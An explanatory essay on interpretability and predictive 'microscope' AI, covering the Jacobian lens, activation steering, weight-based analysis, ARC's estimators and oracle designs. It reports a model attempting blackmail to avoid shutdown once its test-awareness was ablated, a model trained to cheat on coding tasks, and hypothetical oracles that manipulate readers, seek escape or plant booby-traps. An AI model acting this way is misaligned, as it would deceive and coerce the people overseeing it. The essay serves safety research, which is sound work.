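First they built an instrument called the Jacobian lens. They ran the model on a thousand prompts resembling its training text. Backward passes told them how a tiny change in the activations at a given layer would alter the final activations, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging over tokens and prompts gave one grid of numbers for each layer:

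J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The model ran on every prompt, but nobody had to read what it would have written.

To use the lens, they ran the model on a new prompt, took h from a middle layer and computed

softmax(W_U · norm(J h)).

Multiplying by J estimates the final activations without running the remaining layers. The model's usual last step follows, in which norm rescales the numbers, W_U turns them into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This produces a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model output. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

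At this point the researchers were still reading activations, but they were reading them as words, through the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues put a raw protein sequence through the model, the lens showed words for the protein's biological function. This is awkward for the company that gave biologists activations and no text, because biologists with the same lens could turn their file of numbers into something close to an answer.

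Next, the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On fifty prompts of this type, Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time. Each swap required running the model again, this time using its output as the evidence.

The researchers needed the model's output because the lens alone could not distinguish a concept the model was using from one that was merely present. In a test with Spanish passages, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When the researchers asked the model to name a famous author in the passage's language, swapping Spanish for French changed the answer from García Márquez to Hugo. The same swap had no effect when the task was to continue the passage, and the model went on in fluent Spanish.

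The researchers also questioned the model while altering its activations, and it answered in its own words. They told it that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. In one trial, they added the direction for "lightning" while the model processed the question, and it reported lightning. It named the planted concept in most trials.

For a safety test, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant in an invented company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair. It also showed "fake" and "fictional". The researchers ablated the directions for about thirty words like these last two and sampled 30 responses to each of six versions of the scenario. The share of responses in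 which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the ablation exposed a tendency that the model's recognition of the test had hidden. Removing thirty directions may instead have damaged the model's judgement, but the altered model still refused in the large majority of its responses and gave ethical reasons, which counts somewhat against general damage. On either explanation, the researchers had created a system that attempted blackmail in 7% of its responses, while the commercial model never did in the same setting. Nobody came to harm because the emails were fictional. With access to a real mailbox, the altered model would have been more dangerous than the commercial one, even though it was running in a laboratory.

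Two further experiments went beyond inspection. In one, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote thousands of short reflections on how ethical principles applied to its tasks, and the researchers trained it on them. Its average dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Training the model on its own text had changed its weights, so the researchers were no longer studying a frozen model.

In the other experiment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 investigate six transcripts that the same model had produced, along with claims about what had gone on inside it. The investigating copy chose which tokens to examine, called up lens readouts and judged each claim. On four of the six transcripts, it did about as well with the lens as with a more resource-intensive tool. The correct answers were based on that other tool, so this result measures agreement more than accuracy. A team that relies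 on such an investigator is putting a model to work, so by the purpose criterion it has deployed the investigator, even if it is only studying the subject model.

### Checking a model before knowing that it is safe

The first step of Hubinger's recipe is to verify, during training, that the predictor performs no optimization. Unless developers can verify this from the weights alone, they have to run the model before anyone knows that it is safe to run.

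For recordings, the problem is mild. If a model has trained purely on prediction, another pass over text like its training data computes nothing of a new kind. The new element is that a person looks at the results, and a probe's score leaves little room for manipulation. (Today's chatbots are a different case, since part of their training has them write text and sometimes use tools. They have been through the lower rows of the table before any final inspection.)

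Recordings alone seldom settle much. Sharkey and colleagues stress that an interpretation is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it, and they list convincing interpretations that turned out to be false. Many of the tests are interventions, which require running the model and usually reading its output. In the blackmail scenario, even ordinary sampling gave a clean result, which changed only when the researchers altered the activations and sampled again. The most trustworthy checks therefore tend to involve running the model more extensively.

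It is also unclear what a check for optimization should look for. When Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing it with "light" changed the line's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. Whether this is optimization in Hubinger's sense is debatable, but a developer who stopped training at every sign of planning might never get a model that predicts poetry well.

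In discussing related proposals, Hubinger suggests that developers can get around the problem of order by building the checks into training and starting early. The checks should be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, because a deceptive model may start hiding its deception. The first checks are safe because a model that has barely begun training can't deceive anyone. Developers then save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and examine each one. If every checkpoint passes and differs only slightly from the one before, they never have to run a model much more dangerous than one they have already examined.

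Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave: an ordinary baseline, a version trained on invented documents about cheating in programming tasks, a version that then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning (training by reward), and a version that also had safety training. On forty everyday programming requests, they counted how often words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked high in the lens as the model began its reply. The baseline showed almost none. The version trained only on the documents already showed many, so a check at that stage could have warned researchers before the model learned to cheat.

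However, these researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. On requests unrelated to programming, the lens showed no sign of trouble in any version, including the one that cheated. A developer who checked only those requests would have passed every version. Gurnee and colleagues add that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might not show up in the lens at all, much as the model continued a Spanish passage without using the concept "Spanish".

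The argument from small steps also assumes that developers can detect optimization when it first appears. Hubinger sees a major problem if a model can begin optimizing, and perhaps become deceptive, before developers can detect it with their tools. Each later checkpoint would then look like the last because all of them would be hiding the same thing, so checking more often wouldn't help. He suggests verifying an easier property that would rule out deception, such as "myopia", where the model picks its output by a fixed standard and not for its consequences. That would help with a microscope if the tools could confirm the property as reliably in a strong model as in a weak one.

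Developers might also get help from an earlier checkpoint that has passed inspection. In another proposal from Hubinger's paper, a person uses the previous version of a model to oversee the next, so the overseer grows stronger along with the model it inspects. But the earlier checkpoint is then doing real work inside the company, and an error made in inspecting that checkpoint carries over to every later inspection.

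A cautious developer could still use the table as a schedule. At each checkpoint, the team would start with recordings, move on to interventions that reveal one token at a time, and sample longer text only if nothing suspicious had turned up. This would make the early runs safer, but the team would eventually have to decide whether to sample from a strong model that had shown nothing suspicious, without knowing whether the model was safe or the tools had missed something.

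## How much can be learned without running the model

A developer could avoid that decision by studying the weights without running the model. A model that produces no output can't persuade a reader or send a command to a tool. Olah's reverse compilation is an example of this kind of study.

So far, researchers trying to understand a model without running it have had the most success with small or specially built networks. Several methods that start from the weights still involve running the model at some stage.

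### Multiplying the matrices

In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that they could interpret some very small language models directly from the weights. They trained these models with only attention layers, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A standard language model alternates attention layers with multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which process each token separately. An MLP multiplies the token's activations by weights, applies a function such as ReLU to each result, and multiplies by weights again.

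In a one-layer model of this kind, multiplying the right weight matrices together gives two tables for each attention head, the unit that does the copying. One table shows which earlier tokens the head attends to, given the current token. The other shows which next tokens become more likely when it attends to them. For example, a head might attend to "keep" when the current token is "in", and make "mind" more likely. If the same head also handles "keep … at bay", the researchers could predict from the tables, without running the model, that it will mistakenly favour "keep … in bay" too, because the second table doesn't take the current token into account.

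In two-layer models, the heads build on each other's results, and the team also ran these models to find out which combinations of heads mattered. MLPs are even harder to analyze without running the model. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that interpretability researchers have historically treated them as parts they could not break down further. A ReLU unit passes its number on for some inputs and outputs zero for others, so researchers can't simply multiply the matrices on either side of it.

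Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid this problem by changing the layer. Each unit in a bilinear layer has two lists of weights, w and v, and outputs the product

(w · x)(v · x).

Take w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). The output is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), which equals x₁² − x₂². This unit responds positively to the size of the first input and negatively to the size of the second, and it ignores their signs. Anyone can see that from the weights without choosing a value for x. For a full layer, a standard technique called eigendecomposition does the same job. It rewrites any chosen output as

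Σ λ_i (q_i · x)²,

where each q_i is a direction in the input and λ_i is the strength of the layer's response to it.

Pearce and colleagues found that a few directions often accounted for most of the computation in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, and that people could interpret these directions. They report that bilinear layers perform competitively with the usual layers. But the developer has to choose bilinear layers before training, so the method doesn't help with existing ordinary models. *Weight-based Decomposition* adds that some training choices, such as adding noise, make the features easier to interpret.

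Finding a direction in a model is easier than working out what it represents. In an image classifier, a direction in the input is a picture, so a researcher can look at it. Deep inside a language model, a direction is a pattern in numbers that earlier layers computed. The usual way to find out what it means is to look for texts that activate it strongly, which requires running the model.

### Taking the weights apart

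Parameter decomposition works on ordinary networks. It splits each weight matrix W into a sum of very simple matrices, each made from one column of numbers U_c and one row V_cᵀ:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

There are endless ways to write such a sum. Researchers want one in which each piece does a recognisable job and the model needs only a few pieces for any given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation enough to use the approach on networks slightly larger than toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

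A second network estimates, for every token, how necessary each piece is. A program then turns down the pieces that seem unnecessary, sometimes by random amounts and sometimes by amounts chosen to do the most damage. It runs the altered model, compares the predictions with those of the original, and adjusts the pieces until the predictions match with as few necessary pieces as possible. The method yields a description of the weights, but it requires running the model on text a great many times.

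The decomposition has 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 do anything and about 205 matter for a typical token. Many have clear roles. For example, two pieces in an attention layer together detect "it" followed by a form of the verb "to be". The researchers also traced how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets. They edited by hand the weights it uses to predict emotions, and the edit had the effect they expected.

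The account is incomplete. With all the pieces switched on, the decomposed model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training computation. With only the necessary pieces switched on, that figure fell to about 12%. In the search for damaging combinations, the gap between the two models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, on a standard measure where zero means identical predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches would not necessarily be desirable, but they accept that the decomposition has no robustness after 160 steps. A developer therefore couldn't assume that the 205 pieces include everything that might affect the model's behaviour. A model with a trillion weights would also be about 15,000 times larger than this one.

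### The matching sampling principle

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Christiano, want to use a network's weights, instead of test results, to calculate its average behavior over a range of inputs. They are especially interested in rare disasters, because if a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million test runs will probably miss it.

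ARC's guiding conjecture is the matching sampling principle. A summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, *Low probability estimation*, gives the plain version: whatever people can estimate by random sampling, an algorithm that exploits the network's structure should be able to estimate at least as well. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) makes this more exact. Let M be a network, and let x be a random input. Running M on N random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of Var[M(x)]/N. The principle says that there is an estimator G that takes about as much computing time as those N runs and satisfies

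(G − E[M(x)])² ≤ Var[M(x)]/N.

G receives the weights and an explanation of the network's structure, which may be about as long as the weights. Because the explanation could just contain the answer, ARC requires G to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network. G must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works out the answer from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a precise mathematical statement.

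A single unit can show the difference between the two approaches. Suppose the unit has weights (3, 4) and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit outputs ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂). To estimate its average output by sampling, a researcher draws pairs of inputs and runs the unit on each. The pair (1, 1) gives 7, and the pair (1, −1) gives 0 because the weighted sum, 3 − 4, is negative and ReLU turns negative values into 0.

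To calculate the average instead, she notes that z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ is also Gaussian. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. Negative values of z contribute nothing, and the positive ones contribute

∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/50) / (5√(2π)) dz = 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99.

Sampling would need about 85,000 runs to estimate the mean output with a standard error of 0.01, while the formula gives it exactly in one line. The average of the squared output is half of 25, or 12.5, so the variance is 12.5 − 1.99² ≈ 8.52, and the standard error after N runs is √(8.52/N).

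### ARC's result on random networks

The Gaussian formula no longer gives the right average at the next layer. Suppose a neighbouring unit has weights (4, 3). Before the ReLU, its sum has a correlation of 24/25 with the first unit's, so the two outputs, which are never negative, mostly rise and fall together. A unit in the next layer that adds them receives a sum whose distribution is lopsided rather than Gaussian.

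*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that summarizes the activations at each layer without processing any inputs. The summary consists of cumulants, which are the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order statistics that measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The algorithm calculates how each layer changes these statistics and drops those above a chosen order.

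They tested it on networks made entirely of MLP layers, each 256 units wide, with weights drawn at random. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four, the advantage was a factor of 10 to 100. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues also prove, for a fixed depth and certain activation functions, that the advantage grows in proportion to the width when the required accuracy is high enough. (They measured efficiency in arithmetic operations. Their current code spends most of its actual running time on minor steps that this count barely registers.)

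The results on rare events bear more directly on safety. In one test, the network's output was 1 if a certain sum exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a probability. With as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs would take, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs, which is a hundred times too rare for sampling to estimate usefully.

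However, the researchers checked their estimates against the true averages, which they got by running the networks on about 17 billion random inputs. Running random networks is harmless, but if a model seemed too dangerous to run, developers could not make this check. They would have to trust the algorithm based on proofs and its record on other models.

The four-layer network in these tests was untrained and had about 330,000 weights. ARC is now running a public contest to improve on the method. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". The current phase uses random networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep and accepts entries until 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

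### What the weights leave out

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that no calculation can reveal how often people ask a chatbot for homework help and how often for relationship advice. Someone has to measure that from real inputs. ARC accepts this because, unless the data is poisoned, no one has arranged the inputs to deceive researchers, whereas training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers. Researchers could learn the distribution of inputs from examples and then calculate what the network does with it, but ARC has spent very little time on how to do this in practice.

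Trained networks are harder to analyse than random ones. Dropping the higher cumulants works for random weights because those cumulants are small, but training can make them large. ARC reported substantial progress in 2025 on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer was trained. On the general task of finding the structure in a trained network and feeding it to an estimator, the same researcher says ARC doesn't have a single non-trivial problem that it fully understands. *Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's executive director, gives the example of GPT-5.6, a current commercial model. He can give it randomly generated maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict the success rate from the way the model works. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

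Some finished networks might also be unreadable in principle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no observer with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code except which outputs it gives for which inputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, studying the file would be hopeless. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a network, but a developer who wants a guarantee against the worst case can't rule it out by inspecting the weights.

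ARC proposes to watch the training and record each new structure as it forms. It hopes to build the explanation alongside the model, using no more compute than training does. Training runs the model constantly, so this method doesn't avoid running it, but it might still show what the model is like before anyone uses it.

ARC's methods would also be of limited use for a microscope, because ARC doesn't expect people to understand its explanations, which could be as large and baffling as the networks they explain. An algorithm would use them to calculate a number, such as the probability of a catastrophe. That might work for the safety check in Hubinger's recipe, if the developers could express what they were checking for as a calculation, but it would be very little help to a linguist who wanted to learn about French.

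### When a calculation becomes a run

It isn't obvious that ARC's estimators avoid running the model. They calculate with its weights, but so does a forward pass, and someone who worked through a forward pass with pencil and paper would still have run the model.

If the inputs to the earlier unit with weights (3, 4) cluster around (1, −1) instead of zero, and each input has a standard deviation of 1, the average output is about 1.53. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the average is about 0.004. As the spread shrinks to nothing, the average approaches 0, which is exactly what the unit outputs when someone runs it on (1, −1). The same formula therefore describes the unit's general behaviour when the inputs are spread out and gives the result of a single run as the spread approaches zero.

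The same trick would work with a language model. Suppose a researcher used an excellent estimator to find the model's most likely reply to a question, averaged over a few trivial rewordings. She would then have the model's answer, and it would be only technically true that she had never run the model.

ARC also allows its estimators to run the system they are studying. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit with 100 binary inputs, only ten of which affect the output. Once the explanation has pointed this out, the estimator should try all 1,024 combinations of those ten. But it may not generalise without a reason. If it tried 100 of the 2^100 possible inputs, got an output of 1 each time and had no explanation for the pattern, it would keep its existing estimate for the rest. This rule restricts what the estimator may infer from running the circuit. Only a rule against running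 it would settle whether a study counts as deployment on the "any running" criterion.

When the range of inputs is wide, the calculation differs from ordinary use in important ways. It doesn't answer a user's question or feed tokens back into the model, so no plan can develop over a page of text. The readout may be a single number, which gives a manipulative model little opportunity to influence whoever reads it. There is also no individual prompt for the model to recognise as a test. Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in the blackmail scenario, apparently in part because it took the scenario for fiction. An average would include its behaviour without that suspicion if it covered all the emails a real assistant might receive, but not if it covered only invented test scenarios, so the choice of inputs matters as much here as in ordinary testing.

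### A model in a bunker

Suppose researchers solved all these technical problems and could read any set of weights with the power off. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes half-joked about taking extreme precautions by burying a computer in a bunker and training a predictive model there under homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout. After training, people would cut the power, dig the computer out and inspect what the model had learned.

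If a model were trained and then inspected only as a file, without being run again, it would have no network connection or readers during training and couldn't react to the inspectors afterwards. They could take as long as they liked, and could copy the file and examine the copies by different methods. Someone who questions a running model has none of these assurances.

Byrnes nevertheless warned that an ambitious system with the wrong goals could leave "manipulative booby-traps on its hard drive" for people to find later. For example, the inspectors might find what looked like a cure for a disease, carefully worked out but wrong in a way that served the system's goals.

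To set such a trap, the model would need to have goals that reach beyond its next prediction, expect an inspection and have some way of deciding what ended up on the drive. A plain predictor has no use for one. If the model can write files, it can easily control what is on the drive, so the inspectors should discard everything except the weights. If it can't, it could affect its weights only through the way its behaviour in training influences the updates. That seems much harder to do precisely, though it is not clearly impossible.

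One proposed remedy is to keep the model ignorant of the world, for instance by training it only on Nomic, a game in which players change the rules as they go. Byrnes thought this might be safer but would make the model much less useful, because a model that has never encountered biology can't help anyone understand Alzheimer's disease. He suspected that the model could still learn quite a bit about the world by observing its own algorithm.

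The weights can also mislead people even when no one intends it. A model trained on medical records from hospitals that rarely tested women for a certain disease may have learned that women rarely get it. Inspectors could read that false conclusion accurately from the weights, without running the model, and publish it as a discovery.

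## Influence on the people who read the results

The false rule about women and the disease does no harm while it stays in the weights, but it can once an inspector believes it and tells a doctor. A study that sends no commands to any machine can still change what people believe and do, which is much the same reason Filan counted a screen with a person watching it as an actuator.

### From activations to a belief

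Several steps lie between a model's activations and a researcher's belief. Suppose a team has trained a sparse autoencoder and wants to label one of its features. A program finds the snippets of text that activate the feature most strongly. Someone reads a dozen of them, sees that they all concern flooded rivers and labels the feature "river flooding". A viewing tool displays the label beside a coloured bar showing the feature's strength. Months later, a colleague runs the model on a text about house prices, sees the bar for "river flooding" rise and concludes that the model links prices to flood risk. She hasn't seen the snippets or the activation values. If the feature responds to any water damage, including burst pipes, her conclusion may be wrong, and she can't tell from the screen.

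Nobody can label 16 million features by hand, so researchers often have a second language model do it. In the method of *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a program inserts the feature's direction into the labelling model's own activations. A fixed prompt describes that model as an expert in interpreting concepts, and the model, trained on reference explanations, completes the sentence "The target concept is:". The labelling model can also differ greatly from the one under study. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one shared model to describe the activations of several others. A small adapter for each of them converts its activations into input the shared model can use.

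The labelling model is then in use, whether or not the model under study is. By the purpose criterion, the team has deployed the labelling model, as with the copy of Claude that investigated transcripts.

It is also hard to know where a label comes from, because a language model that receives a vague signal about rivers can write a fluent sentence about rivers from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigates whether such descriptions convey anything from inside the studied model, and notes earlier findings that plain-language explanations of a model's behaviour can be unreliable. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* offers some reassurance, because in its tests the factual evidence came mainly from the adapter, while further training of the shared model mostly improved how it handled the task. *Training Language Models to Explain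 Their Own Computations* (2025) trains its explainers to reproduce the results of an existing explanation procedure, so they will presumably learn the procedure's mistakes as well.

### Answers chosen for their effect

Safety researchers worry less about a mistaken label, which misleads people by accident, than about a system that picks its outputs for their effect on the reader. Steven Byrnes writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thinks of an oracle as choosing whichever answer will bring the user's beliefs closest to the truth. Suppose the chance of a flood is 30%, and the user is an optimist who halves every warning she hears. The best answer by this standard is 60%. To find it, the oracle has to predict her reaction to each possible answer and search for the one that leaves her believing 30%. The same search would work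 for any other aim, such as getting her to connect the oracle to the internet.

Byrnes thinks the important safety feature of a microscope is that the AI doesn't model the downstream consequences of its outputs. If it never works out what an output will do to a reader, it can't choose one in order to manipulate or deceive her. No agent can have this feature, since even a robot vacuum cleaner has to model the effects of its motor commands. An oracle could have it or lack it. (Byrnes uses "oracle" broadly, for any system that helps people answer questions, so he counts a microscope as one.)

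He suggested getting it by keeping the user interface out of the training objective. Training would produce a model of the world, and people would separately build the interface for looking at it. He thought interpretability tools were about as good an interface as any. He considered it an open question which training procedure would produce such a world model safely. Hubinger replied that not modelling the consequences was exactly what he wanted from myopia.

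Nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will choose its predictions without taking their effects into account. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call an oracle that does this "consequence-blind". They think this would be ideal for safety but doubt that it would arise by default, and they don't know how to change the training to make it more likely. If a model contains a lot of information about people, much of it will also bear on how people respond to forecasts. Developers would have to keep the model from applying that information to its own forecasts.

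In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) let their predictor forecast the effects of its own answers, but they rule out any training step that rewards it for those effects. Every adjustment depends only on a fixed dataset and the predictor's starting assumptions, so nothing that happens after people read an answer can affect training.

Developers can check this rule more easily than Byrnes's criterion, because they need only the record of how they trained the model. To check Byrnes's criterion, they would have to look inside the model to find out whether it considers its readers. But knowing that a developer followed the rule reveals less about what the finished network computes. Bengio and colleagues address this with an argument from probability. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated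 way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare among the possible ones and that nothing in training favours them. Their proof assumes this rarity and a good deal about how training behaves, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

They also put a guardrail between the predictor and its users, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of harm too much. A microscope would bypass that guardrail because researchers would read the activations before there was any answer to withhold.

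Even a predictor with no aims of its own can pass on a manipulative message, because it may be predicting a manipulative author. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) imagine asking a model to predict a full solution to the alignment problem, published a year from now. People are unlikely to produce one that soon, so the model may conclude that the most likely author is a deceptive AI that wants to fool its readers. It would then write what it expects that AI to write. This can be dangerous even if the model isn't especially clever, just as it would be dangerous to take advice from a person doing their best to imitate a malicious superintelligence.

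Inspecting a model's activations might help researchers notice deception. In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "leverage" before the model had written anything. A predictor imitating a deceiver may well represent the deceit somewhere in its activations, and a researcher who saw it there would have a warning that would be missing from the finished text.

### Forecasts that change events

A forecast can influence people even if no one selected it for its effect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this point about AI systems without goals, whose answers still inform what users decide and do.

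In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) demonstrated the effect with an AI that predicted nothing. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Participants were told that Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take it alone, and otherwise nothing. The contents were already settled, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Participants hadn't seen a prediction or heard how accurate the system was, yet 41 of 100 took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided the contents.

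In a later experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the results after each. The supposed AI always predicted "only Box B" for some of them and "both" for the rest. Although its predictions never changed, its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. This is probably due in part to the payoffs. When the prediction was always "both", Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone got nothing and had good reason to switch. A forecast can thus cause the outcome it predicts with no intelligence behind it. The effect is also not limited to AI. In written scenarios about situations such as job interviews, predictions from a human expert swayed people somewhat more than predictions from an AI.

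The alignment researcher Abram Demski explored where this could lead in "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story of October 2019 in which a company's staff argue about a machine that predicts the future. An intern points out that several predictions might each come true if the machine announced them, so it would need some way to choose between them. A mathematician objects that the machine only adjusts its outputs towards what has happened before, so it might keep changing its predictions without ever settling on a self-fulfilling one. An engineer speculates that the machine might end up making the world harder to predict. Demski later said that he didn't endorse any of the characters' views, and that the ending was partly meant to show that none of them had got it right.

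A small example shows why the intern's worry is serious. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 99% chance if they panic, and they panic whenever a trusted forecaster puts the chance at 50% or more. Then "10%" and "99%" are both correct forecasts once the forecaster has announced them. If the true chance is p and the forecast is also p, the expected squared error is

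p(1 − p),

which is 0.09 for the first forecast and 0.0099 for the second. A forecaster that cared only about accuracy, and took account of its own influence, would announce 99%. It would cut its expected error by almost nine tenths, and it would do so by ruining the bank.

That forecaster chooses its answer for its effect, even though its only goal is accuracy. A different forecaster might take no account of its influence but announce 60% because of bad data. The depositors would still panic. Byrnes's criterion rules out the deliberate choice of 99%, but it does not prevent this accidental panic, because a forecast can have consequences that the model did not consider.

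It is unclear whether a trained predictor would account for its own influence on what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model trained on old data has never influenced that data, so training doesn't teach it whether to account for its influence or ignore it. They worry that a predictor that did account for it would steer towards very predictable worlds. Such worlds are not generally good, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Refusing to act on forecasts of bad outcomes wouldn't fully solve this, because people can still benefit from acting on them. For example, a shareholder who hears that the price will fall is better off selling, even if she would much rather it rose.

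*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that a predictor report a set of estimates in such cases, so that it can't favor one self-fulfilling answer over another. For the bank, an unbiased set would presumably have to include both 10% and 99%, which would be honest but of little help to a depositor.

Reading a forecast from a model's activations doesn't make the forecast safer to publish. If researchers announce that they found a bank's failure predicted inside a respected model, depositors won't care that the model never wrote the prediction. Byrnes hoped that microscopes would extract causal relationships as well as features, which would help here because the researchers could then see that the failure depends on panic. The problem doesn't arise for much of what people might want to learn, such as how a protein folds, because publishing the answer doesn't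 change it.

### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to make oracles safe on very pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, values escape above everything else and has at least one possible answer that would get it released. Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, works like this:

1. People ask a question that an automated system can settle later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
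2. The oracle gives its answer, and chance decides whether anyone will ever read it.
3. Usually people will. In that case the system first shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then shows them the answer.
4. Occasionally the system hides the answer for good, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated judge waits for the real profit and rewards the oracle for how close it came.

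As a formula, the reward is

R = I · S(F, o).

I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the actual profit, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the profit the oracle expects. The oracle's reward is zero whenever people read its answer, so it can't increase its reward by influencing them. Its best strategy is to state the profit it expects if nobody reads the forecast.

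Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network and 26 invented companies. When the network's forecast became public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have made 6, the fully trained network forecasts 6, and if people read that forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. During training, the network's error went to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

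A network that corrected its public forecasts would go from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and settle at 10.5, where the forecast matches the profit. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* explains how a predictor could do this just by making the parts of its forecast consistent, without any notion of itself. The counterfactual oracle stays at 6, which is wrong by 1.8 when made public, but it doesn't select that forecast for its effect on the company.

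The design requires an automated judge that is secure against the oracle, and a participant in the discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* asks how anyone could build a judge and a container that would withstand a superintelligence. The design also requires people to accept that they will never see some answers. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to rephrase the question and ask again, so the oracle would learn from a world that its answers did influence. They add that two companies could each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle would ignore the effect of its own answer on readers but account for the effect of the other's, and the only stable pair of answers would be a self-fulfilling one.

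A microscope can have much the same protection without random erasures. If a developer trains a predictor on old text and nobody looks at its activations until training is over, every training step is like an erasure, because no reader's reaction could have influenced the weights. The protection ends if developers start training on what their interpretability tools show them.

The microscope has the same drawback. Its model's predictions about a company or a bank don't account for the effect of people reading this particular study. Researchers who publish such a finding would have to work out for themselves how the news will change the outcome. They could at least measure the problem by using the lottery here too. They would record a random share of the readouts, leave them unread until the outcomes are known, and compare their accuracy with that of the readouts they published.

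### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits what the oracle can say. People list answers that they believe are each safe, and the oracle picks one. They act on it, see what happens and reward the oracle before asking anything else. For example, the list might contain the companies on a stock exchange, with a reward of 1 for picking the week's best performer and 0 for picking the worst. The oracle must maximize only the current reward. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

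The same danger arises if people split a question between two oracles. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could get the first 5 bits from one oracle and the rest from another. This is fine if they can verify the first half before they request the second, but if they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can contribute half of a dangerous message.

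In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to his two oracles. In one of his own suggestions, the short-list oracle picks one of a million proposed AI safety projects. People fund that project and another chosen at random, and the oracle gets its reward if they later judge its pick to have done better. One reply objected that if a hostile AI were about to emerge that would give the oracle its maximum reward, and one option on the list would stop that AI, the oracle would recommend something else. A short list makes it hard for the oracle to write a manipulative message, but the oracle can still make a bad choice from the list.

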